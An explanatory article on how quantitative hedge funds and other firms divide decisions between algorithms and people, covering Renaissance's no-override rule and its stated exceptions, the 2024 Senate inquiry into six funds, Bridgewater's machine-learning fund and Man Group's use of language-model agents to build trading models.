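# Algorithmic decision-making at quantitative hedge funds and large firms, and the human oversight that remains

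## What does it mean for an algorithm to make the final decision?

In algorithmic decision-making, computer programs make choices that take effect without a person approving each one first. Hedge funds, private investment pools open mainly to institutions and wealthy people, use it to buy and sell securities. Retailers use it to order inventory and set prices, and other large firms use it to approve customers or assign work. The programs range from a few lines of arithmetic to large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of values fitted to data.

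A systematic, or quantitative, fund trades according to rules or models run on computers. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm, is the best-known example. In a discretionary fund, people choose the trades, whatever tools they use. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because almost everyone in the business uses algorithms for something. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, describes professional trading without computer algorithms as now an exception. A manager who picks a share after reading the company's accounts may well have a program carry out the purchase. Saying that "the algorithm decides" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which decision is meant.

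### Five levels of decision

A firm that relies on an algorithm makes decisions at five levels.

| Level | At a fund | At a retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Earn as much as possible for a given amount of risk | Keep shelves full without much waste |
| Model | Which data and patterns to forecast from | How to forecast demand for each product |
| Limits | The most the fund may hold of one share, or borrow | The largest order a store may place |
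| Individual action | Buy 200,000 shares today | Order six cases of yoghurt tonight |
| Order to stop | Cancel all orders and switch the program off | Suspend automatic ordering |

An algorithm can make the final decision on every individual action while people control the other four levels. *From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in quantitative investment, describes such a design, in which the program searches for the best portfolio but the investor defines "best" and sets the constraints.

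The levels can overlap. Many models update themselves on new data, and ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change in a model's output. The firm then has a new model that no person decided to adopt. To address this, ESMA includes retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

People at a firm also have different roles in algorithmic decisions. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) distinguish those who decide to introduce a system from those who build it, those who use it, those who evaluate it and those who have the authority to halt it. An employee may have to answer for a system's results without any power to change it. Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible only for what they had the scope to decide. This is a moral claim, but it also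 gives a practical way to read an organisation chart, by looking for the person who can switch the system off.

### One share order, from data to trade

Suppose a fund has $1 billion and trades shares in a thousand companies. One is a toolmaker whose shares cost $40 each. The company and the figures are fictional, but the steps follow the sequence that Cao and colleagues set out.

Overnight, a program collects prices, trading volumes and company reports and puts them into a common format. If a company has split each share in two, the program must halve the older prices, or the split will look like a crash in the share price. People chose the data suppliers, and a person could still reject a faulty feed before trading opens.

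The next step is the signal, a measured pattern that a model uses to forecast a price. The fund's researchers have noticed that when shares fall further than their industry over a week, and no news explains the difference, they tend to recover a little. The toolmaker has fallen 6% and its industry 1%, so the signal is five percentage points. People made the decision at this step months ago, when researchers ran a backtest, a test of the strategy on historical data, and their managers approved the pattern for use in the model.

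The backtest also showed that, on average, a tenth of such a gap closed within the following week, so the program forecasts that the toolmaker will beat its industry by 0.5% over the next week. A person could intervene by setting the forecast to zero, perhaps because the company has just announced a lawsuit that is not yet in the data.

A forecast does not fix how much to buy. For that the program also needs the share's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns over a stated period, here 4% a week. Let $r$ be the forecast gain, $c$ the cost of trading, $\sigma$ the volatility and $\lambda$ a number that expresses how strongly the fund wishes to avoid risk. In the simplest version, with one share, the program picks the fraction $w$ of the fund's capital that maximises

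$$(r-c)\,w-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sigma^{2}w^{2},$$

and the solution is $w=(r-c)/(\lambda\sigma^{2})$. With $r$ at 0.5%, $c$ at 0.1% and $\lambda$ at 100, the answer is 2.5% of the fund, or $25 million. (A real program solves for all thousand shares together and allows for their tendency to fall at the same time.) But the managers have capped every holding at 1%. The target drops to $10 million, or 250,000 shares, and since the fund already owns 50,000, the program issues an order for 200,000. The people who wrote the cap settled the size of this holding without ever looking at the toolmaker.

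The managers also set the fund's leverage, which is its exposure to investments relative to its investors' capital. Funds usually increase leverage by borrowing. If a fund holds three dollars of shares for every dollar of capital, a 2% fall in the shares means its investors lose 6% of their capital.

Before the order leaves the firm, automatic pre-trade limits block it if it exceeds a set size, price or exposure. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which are alerts that a trader may dismiss, from hard blocks, which a trader should not be able to override alone. To let an order through a hard block, the firm has to review the limit, with its risk and compliance staff involved.

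The program then executes the order. Cao and colleagues explain that this is a separate task because a large purchase pushes up the price the buyer pays, so the program splits the order into smaller pieces and chooses when to send each. Here it sends 400 orders of 500 shares, roughly one a minute through the American trading day. A trader at a screen could slow the buying, cancel what remains, or use a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops the algorithm from sending new ones.

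Afterwards, a monitoring program compares the results with the forecasts and passes corrections back to the earlier steps. People watch some of the same figures, especially the drawdown, which is the fall in the fund's value from its last peak. A fund that loses $300 million from a peak of $1.2 billion has a drawdown of 25%, and by then someone is probably considering whether to stop trading.

British rules treat choosing a trade and carrying it out as separate acts. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires an investment firm's trade report to name the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* requires a second entry for the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue or the conditions of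 the order. The toolmaker trade would have an algorithm in both entries. A discretionary manager's trade might have a person in the first and an algorithm in the second. The entries are less informative about a trade that a model proposed and a manager approved, because the firm must attribute the decision to one or the other.

A retailer's stock order goes through the same steps, with lower stakes. A supermarket's program records that one store has 30 pots of a yoghurt left (data). Sales rise on warm weekends, and a warm weekend is coming (signal), so the program predicts that the store will sell 80 pots before the delivery after next (forecast). It adds 20 as a reserve, subtracts the 30 in stock and rounds the remaining 70 up to six cases of twelve (choice). The store has room for 120 pots, so the order is within the limit, and the program sends it to the warehouse. The store manager, who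 knows that there is a fair in town on Saturday, could raise the order to seven cases. She has hours to make the change and information that the program lacks, whereas a trader watching the 212th slice of the toolmaker order usually has neither the time nor the extra information.

### Approval, supervision and override

Prior approval means that a person must agree before a decision takes effect. Under supervision, decisions take effect without that agreement, but a person watches and can intervene. A person can override the algorithm under either arrangement by changing or cancelling what it decided or recommended. For example, a store manager overrides an ordering program if she edits an order before it goes out or recalls it an hour later.

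The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" approaches to human oversight. In datacraft's *Human oversight*, whose definitions draw on the EU's, a human in the loop intervenes in every decision, which amounts to prior approval. A human on the loop intervenes during design and through monitoring, so the term covers supervision and some of the work of building the model. A human in command decides when and how to use the system.

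The number and speed of orders make it hard for trading firms to have people approve each one in advance. If a fund splits a thousand orders a day into 400 pieces each, it sends 400,000. Checking each piece for five seconds would take about 556 hours, or some 85 people working the whole trading day. Approving only the thousand original orders, at 30 seconds each, would take a little over eight hours. Two people could do that overnight, and a signal that lasts a week would lose little value in the meantime. But a signal that lasts two seconds would expire before anyone could read the order. Fast traders therefore have to apply human judgement earlier, when they design the model and set its limits, and then supervise the trading.

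Even where a person must still approve each order in advance, the approval can make no difference. If a trader approves every order, the fund holds the same portfolio it would have held without her. She may be checking carefully and have seen only sound orders, or she may have stopped reading them. Her record looks the same either way, and the only way to tell is to see what she does with an order that is wrong. Adensamer and colleagues report a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that did nearly this. Participants used a program that gave good advice on diagnosing faults until it gave bad advice, and all of them turned out to be checking it less than they should have. The same review reports a more encouraging study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in which staff who screened reports of child maltreatment worked with a scoring system that was accidentally faulty and made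 reasonable choices about which wrong scores to overrule. Those staff were making professional judgements about individual cases. A trader who has five seconds and a share code to go on is much closer to the laboratory participants, and probably in a worse position to catch a mistake.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer has determined any one of an order's parameters, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a person signs off the order. It therefore rejects the argument, which some firms might make, that they do no algorithmic trading because a trader authorises the orders. ESMA's category is wider than algorithmic decisions in the strict sense, since it also includes orders that a person must approve first.

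People supervising a system are especially likely to become complacent when they monitor it passively and act only if something goes wrong, according to research reviewed by Adensamer and colleagues. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. A trader who used to judge companies now has to notice when a program starts to go wrong after weeks of working normally, which takes a different skill that a good stock-picker may not have.

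### What "run by AI" covers

Programs described as "run by AI" differ greatly in how much they leave people to decide. With fixed rules, a person writes the instruction, such as "buy when a share has fallen five points further than its industry", and anyone who reads it can see why the program placed an order. With machine learning, people choose the data, the quantity to predict and the method, and the program derives the rule from examples. That rule may combine hundreds of weak patterns, some of which are coincidences in past data. Fitting a model to such coincidences, called overfitting, makes the model do badly on new data, and Cao and colleagues count it among the main challenges. Because nobody wrote the rule down, a person who doubts an order may not find a stated reason they can dispute.

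A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools. It might read company filings, propose a new signal, write the code and run the backtest. In March 2025, Cao and colleagues judged that language models were still at an early stage of practical use in this field. Agents matter to the five levels because they can do some of the work on the trading model, whereas people do all of that work when a system follows fixed rules.

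Hedge funds do not agree on terms such as "AI trading". Majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee questioned six firms for the *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024). Citadel said it does not use the term "AI trading". Bridgewater called its investment programs "expert systems". A magazine had described Numerai as a fund where an artificially intelligent system chooses all the trades, but Numerai said it does no AI trading, a term it reserves for fully autonomous systems that place trades in the market. The staff concluded that all six firms used technology that meets the definition of AI in a 2019 statute, but several firms disagreed.

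All six firms also said that people review their systems and trading decisions, and that they do not generally let machine learning trade without human involvement. The firms gave these accounts to a committee that was considering new rules for them. Even if accurate, the accounts reveal little about who makes the final decision, because a person who sets the objective once a year is "involved" in every trade that follows. The staff also found that none of the six had defined a specific point at which a person must intervene.

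### Three tests

Assessing human involvement in a given case requires knowing who can intervene, how often they do, and how their interventions affect results.

Who can intervene depends on who has the authority to act at a given level and within a given time. A risk officer who can halt all trading in a second and a trader who can dismiss a soft block both count as human oversight, but their powers are very different. Measuring how often they intervene requires a record, and a count near zero is ambiguous for the same reason that the trader's unbroken run of approvals is.

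Results are the hardest to establish, because they have to be compared with something that did not happen. If a trader cancels the toolmaker order, the fund can use later prices to estimate what the shares would have earned, but not how far its own buying would have moved the price. A lender that overrides its model and refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

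## What do people still decide at Renaissance Technologies?

Renaissance Technologies has a reputation for letting its computers trade without interference. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, described this policy in "Mathematics, Common Sense, and Good Luck", a public lecture at San Francisco State University on 25 October 2014 (American Mathematical Society, *The 2014 Einstein Public Lecture in Mathematics*). He said that "the only rule is we never override the computer" (transcribed in Hopkins, 2021, *Jim Simons*), and that nobody at the firm comes in one day and stops a trade because it seems crazy.

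The rule concerns individual trades and leaves open who sets the objective, approves the model, fixes the limits or orders a stop. Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a brochure the firm filed with the American securities regulator, the SEC, answers some of those questions and lists circumstances in which people at the firm do intervene in the trading.

### Simons's reason for the rule

Simons argued that if managers sometimes cancel the model's trades, the fund's trading depends on both the model and the managers, but a backtest covers only the model. Nobody can work out whether a manager would have canceled a trade on a given day in the past.

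Alpha Architect (2013), an investment firm's blog, posted much the same argument a year earlier, apparently also from Simons. The speaker criticises firms whose traders follow a model when they like its advice and ignore it when they don't. He says that to simulate such a firm, you would have to know how the trader felt getting out of bed thirteen years ago. His own firm therefore followed its models "slavishly", however smart or dumb a trade looked at the time.

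Suppose a backtest of 1,000 trades shows a profit of $10 million, and that managers would have cancelled the 50 trades that looked strangest to them. If those 50 were typical, cancelling them would have cost 5% of the profit, or $500,000. But a trade can be profitable because other investors also find it strange and leave it alone. If the 50 strangest trades earned $3 million, cancelling them would have cost 30% of the profit. The managers might equally have cancelled the 50 worst trades, which would have increased the profit. The backtest cannot distinguish these cases because there is no record of which trades the managers would have found strange.

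This argument is a good one against casual overrides, but it doesn't fully support Simons's "never". It shows that a firm cannot know in advance how its managers' overrides will affect returns, not that the overrides lose money. A firm could log each override and later compare the result with what the model would have earned, although a firm that overrides twice a year would need decades to collect a useful sample. It could also turn a manager's judgement into a written rule, such as "halve every position when borrowing costs double", and backtest that rule, which would then be part of the model.

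The argument is weakest when the present is unlike anything in the historical data. A backtest on years without a pandemic is a poor guide to how the model will perform in one, even if nobody interferes. So a manager who intervenes then gives up much less certainty than one who cancels an odd-looking trade in normal conditions.

Simons was also describing his own firm, and in that passage he supported the rule only by saying that it had worked. He no longer ran the firm day to day. According to ABCQuant's fact sheet *Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) LLC Series B*, Peter Brown had been co-chief executive since January 2010.

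### What the computers decide

In 2020 Renaissance managed four families of funds. Medallion traded many kinds of asset over short periods. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Funds (RIEF) held shares listed on American exchanges, often for much longer. The other two, RIDA and RIDGE, traded shares around the world, and RIDA also traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

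Renaissance Technologies names four kinds of statistical model behind its trades: forecast, risk, cost and beta models. The first three correspond to terms in the formula for the toolmaker trade. Forecast models estimate the expected gain, $r$, cost models estimate the cost of trading, $c$, and risk models estimate the volatility, $\sigma$. For a whole portfolio, risk models must also estimate how far different holdings move together. The firm has not published its formulas, so this comparison is only between what each model does and what each term represents.

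The beta model estimates exposure to the market as a whole. If $R_i$ is the return on share $i$ and $R_m$ the return on the market, the share's beta is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_m)}{\operatorname{Var}(R_m)}.$$

A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 3% when the market falls 2%. A fund's beta is the sum of its holdings' betas, each multiplied by the holding's size as a fraction of the fund's capital. Short positions count as negative. (To go short, a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.)

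RIEF shows why this model matters. The fund aims for a beta of 0.4 or lower against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. ABCQuant describes an automated process that builds a portfolio of thousands of long and short positions, averaging $1.75 of shares owned and $0.75 of shares sold short for each dollar of capital. If every share had a beta of 1, the fund's beta would be $1.75-0.75=1$, and it would rise and fall with the market. To reach 0.4, the program has to own shares that move less than the market and go short in shares that move more. For example, average betas of 0.8 for the shares it owns and 1.33 for the ones it has sold short would give

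$$1.75\times0.8-0.75\times1.33\approx0.4.$$

If the shares the fund owns start to move one for one with the market in a crisis, the fund's beta rises to about 0.75, and it loses about 15% instead of 8% when the market falls 20%. The program keeps using the old beta until new data change the estimate. Renaissance Technologies raised a similar concern in the brochure it filed on 30 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, which warned investors that its beta models "in recent volatile markets have not performed as expected".

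Renaissance holds thousands of positions, so a person's opinion of one company would rarely matter much to the result. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, which compiles the firm's regulatory filings, lists $75.8 billion in reported holdings for the third quarter of 2025. The ten largest made up 11.47% of that, an average of just over 1% each. Medallion also turns its portfolio over quickly. Renaissance does not normally vote at the annual meetings of companies whose shares Medallion holds, partly because the fund is unlikely to still own the shares on the day of the vote that it held on the earlier date that determines who may vote.

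### When two funds want the same share

The models for each fund family run on separate machines that do not interact, so two families can try to trade the same share at the same time. The firm has written rules for these cases.

If both funds are buying, or both are selling, the systems keep the orders separate and randomly select one to go first. Going first is a limited advantage because Renaissance does not control when or how the market fills an order, so the second may be filled before the first. If one fund is buying while the other is selling, a prearranged algorithm delays one of the trades.

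Randomness matters here because the firm has a financial reason to favour the Medallion family. It can take up to 44% of the profits on some Medallion interests, but at most 10% in the other three families. A trader who chose which order went first would have to resist that incentive many times a day, whereas the people who wrote the rule had to deal with it only once.

A random draw does not solve slower conflicts. If Medallion buys a share heavily in the morning, RIEF may have to pay more for it in the afternoon. Renaissance says it periodically checks whether Medallion's trading is materially harming the other funds. If so, it tries to correct the problem by adjusting how Medallion or the other funds trade, even though the adjustment may hurt one of them. The brochure does not specify how much of this work people do, but somebody at the firm probably has to decide at least what counts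 as material harm.

### When people intervene

In its brochure, Renaissance describes the computer as "merely an aid" that organises information and executes algorithms people have developed. The firm also says there that it "on occasion intervenes" in its trading systems.

The first ground is the hardest to reconcile with Simons's rule. In rare circumstances, the firm intervenes to manage risk when it considers the risk substantially higher than its models estimate, which means a person has judged that what the computer is doing is too dangerous.

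People could have good reasons for such a conclusion. Risk models learn from past data, which may show no sign that a government is about to close an exchange. Models could also miss crowding, which occurs when many investors hold similar positions and one investor's sales cause losses for the others. Renaissance Technologies warns that other firms may already have models like its own and that its funds can lose money when those firms sell. Prices may look calm until the selling starts, so a model that learns from prices could underestimate the danger. A person who hears that a large rival is in trouble might act sooner. She might also be wrong about the rival, and the firm could not use a backtest to measure how often such judgments are right.

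The firm also intervenes to correct or update data and "operational parameters". Correcting a bad price is consistent with Simons's argument. Researchers assume in a backtest that the data are right, so fixing an error makes the live system more like the one they tested. Changing a parameter is harder to classify. Doubling $\lambda$, the risk-aversion number in the toolmaker formula, would halve every holding that the formula alone determines, which is a far larger intervention than cancelling one order. Renaissance does not list the parameters its staff can change. They may include only routine settings, such as an exchange's opening hours, or also something like $\lambda$.

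Regulation is another stated reason for human decisions, and a case in Spain shows why a firm might need people to handle it. In 2017 the Spanish authorities banned short selling in the shares of Liberbank, a Spanish bank, and Renaissance then sold some Liberbank shares that its funds owned. The Spanish securities regulator, the CNMV, decided that this broke the ban, even though it was not a short sale, because it increased the net short position of the funds Renaissance managed.

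If one fund is short 5 million shares and another owns 3 million, together they are net short 2 million. If the second fund then sells 1 million of its shares, the combined net short position rises to 3 million, even though that fund has only sold shares it owned. Renaissance paid a €150,000 fine in June 2019 and appealed to a Spanish court, arguing that the authorities had applied the rule more broadly than its wording allowed.

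If the two positions belong to different fund families, a model confined to one family's machine lacks data on the combined total. Renaissance has not disclosed how the Liberbank positions were divided, so this may not be what happened in 2017. But models that run separately are poorly suited to following a ban that applies to the firm's funds together, and somebody has to notice the ban, interpret it and change what the machines are allowed to do.

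The last ground covers any other "exceptional or compelling circumstances". It is broad enough to permit almost anything.

The SEC did not verify the brochure. Companies write such documents partly to protect themselves, and an investment firm has an incentive to mention any intervention it might ever make. Even so, Renaissance says that it *does* intervene on the first three grounds and that it *may* intervene on the last. Simons's "never" was therefore too strong as a description of the firm in 2020.

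Simons's account may have been closer to the truth in 2014. Renaissance updates its brochure annually and amended the section on trading methods and risks for the 2020 edition, so the list is evidence only about that year, and its wording may have changed since. The two accounts are also compatible on one important point, since none of the three specific grounds allows a manager to cancel a purchase because he dislikes the company. Simons's rule probably still holds in that narrower form, as a ban on second-guessing the forecasts.

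### Objectives, limits and changes to the models

People have much more routine influence over the other levels of decision. They choose each fund's objective. RIEF's is to beat the S&P 500 after allowing for risk, while RIDA's is to earn the highest long-term return it can near a target level of volatility. Those two objectives could lead to quite different portfolios from the same market data.

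People can also change an instruction. RIEF was previously designed to stay $100 net long for each $100 of capital, with the shares it owned exceeding its short positions by that amount. ABCQuant reports that Renaissance planned to turn this target into a ceiling from February 2023, with no minimum. WhaleWisdom's summary of the firm's March 2025 filing states the new objective. The change allowed the program to hold a smaller net position whenever its models selected one. Such a decision can alter thousands of holdings without breaking Simons's rule, because nobody has to reject any individual trade.

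People also set limits on what the program may trade. In 2020, for instance, Medallion could trade bitcoin futures, but Renaissance restricted it to cash-settled contracts on one exchange, the CME.

The most senior staff in research, production trading, research infrastructure and data meet weekly to review proposed changes to the models and approve them when appropriate. This is prior approval applied to the model instead of the trade, so one approved change can affect every order that follows. It is more realistic than approving orders one by one, because the staff can ask for a backtest and take a week to think about a change.

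The same meeting may discuss the previous week's performance and "any matters that led to system adjustments". That phrase suggests that staff sometimes adjust a system first and explain the change to their seniors afterwards. If so, the firm approves planned changes in advance and reviews urgent ones later, which would make sense because waiting until the next meeting could be expensive.

Renaissance tries to keep clients' preferences from affecting its trading. When two investors in RIDGE were unable to take part in gains or losses on a small number of securities, the fund kept trading those securities rather than dropping them. Renaissance took on the two investors' share of the gains and losses itself, and could hedge that exposure on its own account. The firm did accept restrictions from clients on two separate institutional accounts.

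Renaissance makes several important decisions outside its trading models. It selects brokers on price, reliability, financial strength and other factors. It can also suspend or delay investors' withdrawals in extraordinary circumstances. Doing so could affect an investor's money more than any trade, particularly in a crisis, when selling positions to repay some investors may hurt the rest.

### What outsiders cannot check

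People at Renaissance control the objectives, the limits and the approval of models, and they can intervene in trading when they think the circumstances justify it. Computers choose the individual trades in ordinary conditions. Less is public about who can order trading to stop. The firm's 2025 filing names a head of risk control, according to WhaleWisdom, but the title does not establish whether that person can halt a fund alone or must first persuade the chief executives. The 2020 brochure does not identify who intervenes either.

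The frequency of interventions is also unknown. "Rare" could mean once a decade or several times a year, and it describes only interventions for risk, so staff might still correct data every morning. The firm has not published a comparison of its results with what the models would have earned without intervention, so public evidence does not show whether interventions help or hurt.

Investors in the funds can learn little more than outsiders about what people still decide. All of them receive monthly performance reports, and some investors in the institutional funds can see individual positions each quarter, after a delay. This information might show that a fund had become smaller or safer, but not whether a model or a person made the change.

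Staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee questioned six firms, including Renaissance. They found that the firms reviewed for accuracy and safety at different points, at different intervals and with different people, and did not tell investors how or when. The staff recommended that regulators require regular audits of AI trading systems, and that funds keep an audit trail for any trade involving such a system. If the trail also recorded each manual change, an auditor could count Renaissance's interventions and begin to estimate their effect.

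## How do other quantitative funds divide decisions between people and models?

Besides Renaissance, the Senate staff's June 2024 report covered Citadel, Bridgewater Associates, WorldQuant, Numerai and AI Capital Management. Their answers allow a rough comparison of how such firms divide decisions between people and models, though some have changed considerably since, Bridgewater most of all.

### The 2024 Senate inquiry

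Staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held briefings with the firms between July 2023 and January 2024. They also received written answers from the firms, some as late as June 2024, and consulted regulators and outside experts. Most of what they learned about the firms' internal procedures came from the firms themselves.

The six are not a representative sample. Citadel reported $397 billion in regulatory assets, a measure that includes assets bought with borrowed money, and $63 billion in investment capital. AI Capital Management traded less than $10 million of its own money and had no outside clients.

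As the first section noted, all six funds said that people review their systems and trades, but none specified when a person must intervene. Some largely rely on their systems, while others told the staff that trading decisions require human intuition.

The staff found no American regulation on when a hedge fund must test its AI systems or whether a person must take part in trading decisions. Registered advisers had to describe their methods and material risks to clients, but they did not have to appoint anyone to approve trades. The staff recommended that the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, set minimum standards for testing and for the role of people. The staff also wanted funds to track every change to a system in use.

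When the staff published, the SEC's 2023 proposal on "predictive data analytics" was still pending. It would have required investment advisers to identify and neutralise conflicts of interest arising from the technology, such as a program that steers clients towards whatever earns the adviser most. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have settled who must approve a trade, because it concerned conflicts of interest. According to *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a 2026 commentary from the McCombs School of Business, the CFTC launched an Innovation Task Force in March that covers AI and autonomous systems, along with crypto and prediction markets.

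### Why the answers are hard to compare

Suppose a program learns from past prices and picks 300 trades every evening, and an employee presses a button to send them to the market. Is this "AI trading"?

Numerai would presumably not call this AI trading, because it reserves the term for fully autonomous systems that place trades, and here a person places them. AI Capital Management would ask whether the program can update its own rules, which it treats as the defining feature of AI trading. Renaissance would probably say yes, because it prefers to read "AI" as "machine learning" and regards AI trading as a kind of quantitative trading. Citadel would object to the question, because it considers the term an inaccurate label for decades-old methods. All four answers could be honest, but a reader who saw only the answers might think the firms were describing four different systems.

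Numerai's case is similar. It runs a tournament in which outside contestants submit daily stock predictions using a dataset covering 5,000 companies worldwide. Numerai uses the predictions to generate a suggested list of shares to trade, and a program called an optimizer accounts for legal restrictions and other factors. The magazine's description of Numerai and the firm's denial can both be right, because the magazine was writing about choosing trades and Numerai about placing them. British trade reports record these two acts separately.

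Numerai also told the staff that people approve its systems in several stages before deployment, and that it keeps an audit trail of the steps behind each trade. This prior approval does not show whether anyone studies the daily list before sending it. The tournament also divides the human role in an unusual way, because many of the people who build the forecasting models do not work for the fund and presumably cannot stop it from trading.

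Citadel said it did not use machine learning for fully automated trading, partly because it did not think the current tools were good enough. It could still fully automate trading by other methods, such as fixed rules. The firm also uses machine learning to create some of the signals that go into its quantitative or discretionary strategies. If one of these signals accounts for most of a forecast, and conventional software turns that forecast into an order, the signal has largely determined the trade even though no machine-learning system placed it.

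### Where people review the models

WorldQuant gave the staff a fuller account of its process. It calls each of its forecasting models an "alpha", although elsewhere in finance the word means the return beyond what exposure to known market risks would have earned. An employee writes an alpha, and the firm stores it in a shared library if it passes review and quality checks. Portfolio managers then combine alphas into a trading strategy, sometimes using a machine-learning system to find the best combination. The managers review the result, and the strategy must go through the firm's usual testing and approval before it trades real money.

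The size of the library limits how much of this work people can do. By 2017 it held about 4 million alphas, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 67,000 hours, or 33 working years. Software must therefore do much of the checking, and a manager's judgement matters more in reviewing finished strategies. She can see whether a strategy holds too much of one industry or would have lost heavily in a past crisis, but she is much less likely to know why the machine-learning system preferred one set of alphas to another.

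AI Capital Management tries to avoid that problem by using smaller models whose decisions its staff can follow. The firm said that large trading models remain prone to overfitting because there is only one market history to train them on, whereas developers of image-recognition software can reduce overfitting by collecting more pictures. A small model may miss patterns that a larger one would find, but it gives a reviewer a realistic chance of spotting a bad reason for a trade.

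Renaissance, for its part, told the staff that people monitor its trades and results around the clock. That is supervision of trading in progress, whereas WorldQuant's answer was mostly about approving strategies in advance. Both firms could truthfully say that humans review their systems, but only Renaissance's answer describes anyone who would be watching if an approved strategy went wrong at three in the morning. (WorldQuant did say that it keeps testing its models after deployment, as did the other five.)

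### Bridgewater's learned rules

For decades Bridgewater has run what it calls an expert system. People work out how they think economies and markets behave and write their conclusions as rules, which computers apply. In a hypothetical example, an economist might believe that bonds do badly when a government spends heavily and inflation is already rising. Once she has written that rule, a computer can check thirty countries against it every day and trade accordingly. A colleague who doubts one of the trades can find the rule and argue with her about it.

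Bridgewater's newer strategy, AIA (short for "artificial investment associate"), moves people one step further from the trade. "Humans train the machine that determines the rules", according to an Institutional Investor article that Bridgewater quotes on its website.

Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, a page about the unit that runs the strategy, describes the firm's goal as a "fully artificial investor" that can outcompete humans. According to the page, the firm's systems set out their reasoning so that people can question and improve it. This could restore some of what the firm loses when nobody writes the rules. But the written reasoning helps a reviewer only if it actually led to the trade. A plausible explanation that had little to do with the decision could make the reviewer more confident in a bad decision.

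Bridgewater's answers to the Senate quickly went out of date. In a letter of 1 December 2023, the firm said it was not using machine learning in its investment process, except to help some staff estimate trading costs. A press report the week before had described plans for a fund that would use AI models at every step, and Bridgewater said in the same letter that it expected to launch a small allocation based on machine learning soon. Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, later reported that the firm had been testing the strategy since late 2023 with about $100 million from Pure Alpha, its flagship fund.

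The letter may well have been accurate when Bridgewater sent it, but it probably wasn't by the end of that month. The staff published their report in June 2024, and on 1 July the new fund began trading almost $2 billion from outside clients, using machine learning as the primary basis for its decisions. A regulator who relied on a questionnaire every year or two could miss a change this large.

The fund has since grown to over $4.5 billion, out of about $102 billion that Bridgewater manages, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, from 1 October 2026. The strategy's share of the firm's assets has therefore risen from about 0.1% in the test to more than 4%.

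### Who can stop an AIA trade?

Greg Jensen, the co-chief investment officer who runs the fund, told Basak at the launch that people would help manage risk, acquire data and execute trades. In September 2026 he described two ways Bridgewater uses AI. In one, models assist human portfolio managers. In the other, as the German article *KI schlägt Menschen beim Investieren* summarises it, the AI leads the investment decision and people keep control. Jensen said both had been profitable so far.

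"Control" could mean that someone approves every position before the fund takes it, or only that a risk officer can switch the system off. Bridgewater told the Senate in a letter that its employees oversee the inputs and outputs of any machine-learning system, which fits either meaning. None of these accounts specifies who can cancel an AIA trade, how quickly, or on what grounds. Jensen said at the launch that investors often asked how the firm would prevent the machine from getting out of control.

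The strategy still employs many people. In late 2023 the AIA lab had 20 investors and machine-learning experts, according to the press report that the Senate staff cited. Reuters counted 80 people on Jensen's "Artificial Investor" team in October 2026. They presumably spend most of their time building and training the system, so they greatly influence its trades without having to approve each one.

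Jensen said in September 2026 that human intuition still carries more weight in Pure Alpha and works better, though the gap is closing, as Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* reported. He thought AI was a couple of years from being significantly better than all of Bridgewater's people combined, but admitted this was partly a forecast. Jensen oversees both strategies, so he is well placed to compare them. He also sells an AI fund and was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, so he has reasons to be optimistic about the technology.

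The returns do not show which approach is better. All the figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. In 2025 the AIA fund gained 11% and Pure Alpha II gained 34%, its best year ever, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. In the first half of 2026 both strategies gained 8.1%, according to CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*. By late September AIA was up 16.4%, and Pure Alpha finished the month up 18.4%. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the risk each fund took. It would also compare two mixtures of people and machines, because Bridgewater uses AIA's insights and tools in Pure Alpha.

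AIA's record is also short. Reuters reported an annualised return of 13.2% since late 2023, which apparently includes the months when the strategy was a $100 million test. Three months earlier, CNA had reported 11.3%. The fund gained about 7.7% between the two reports, and that one quarter raised the average for almost three years by nearly two percentage points.

### Agents that write models, and agents that trade

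Man Group, a large asset manager with both systematic and discretionary funds, lets language-model agents build trading models, but people decide whether to use them. Gary Collier, its chief technology officer, described the process on a Bloomberg podcast in July 2026, according to a transcript by The Transcript Desk (*One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). Some agents read academic papers and dataset descriptions for ideas worth testing. Others write the code, fetch the market data and run the backtests, and further agents evaluate the results. A human investment committee then reviews the models that pass this evaluation. Collier thought the committee had approved 15 or 20 models to trade clients' money.

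Renaissance's senior staff give the same kind of approval at their weekly meeting, but at Man Group the proposal may come from software. This makes the committee's task harder in one respect, because a human researcher can explain her doubts and what she tried first, whereas a committee reviewing an agent's work has to ask for a record of the failed attempts. If agents try a thousand worthless ideas, some will do well in a backtest by luck. Collier did not say how many candidates the committee had turned down, so it is hard to tell how demanding the review is.

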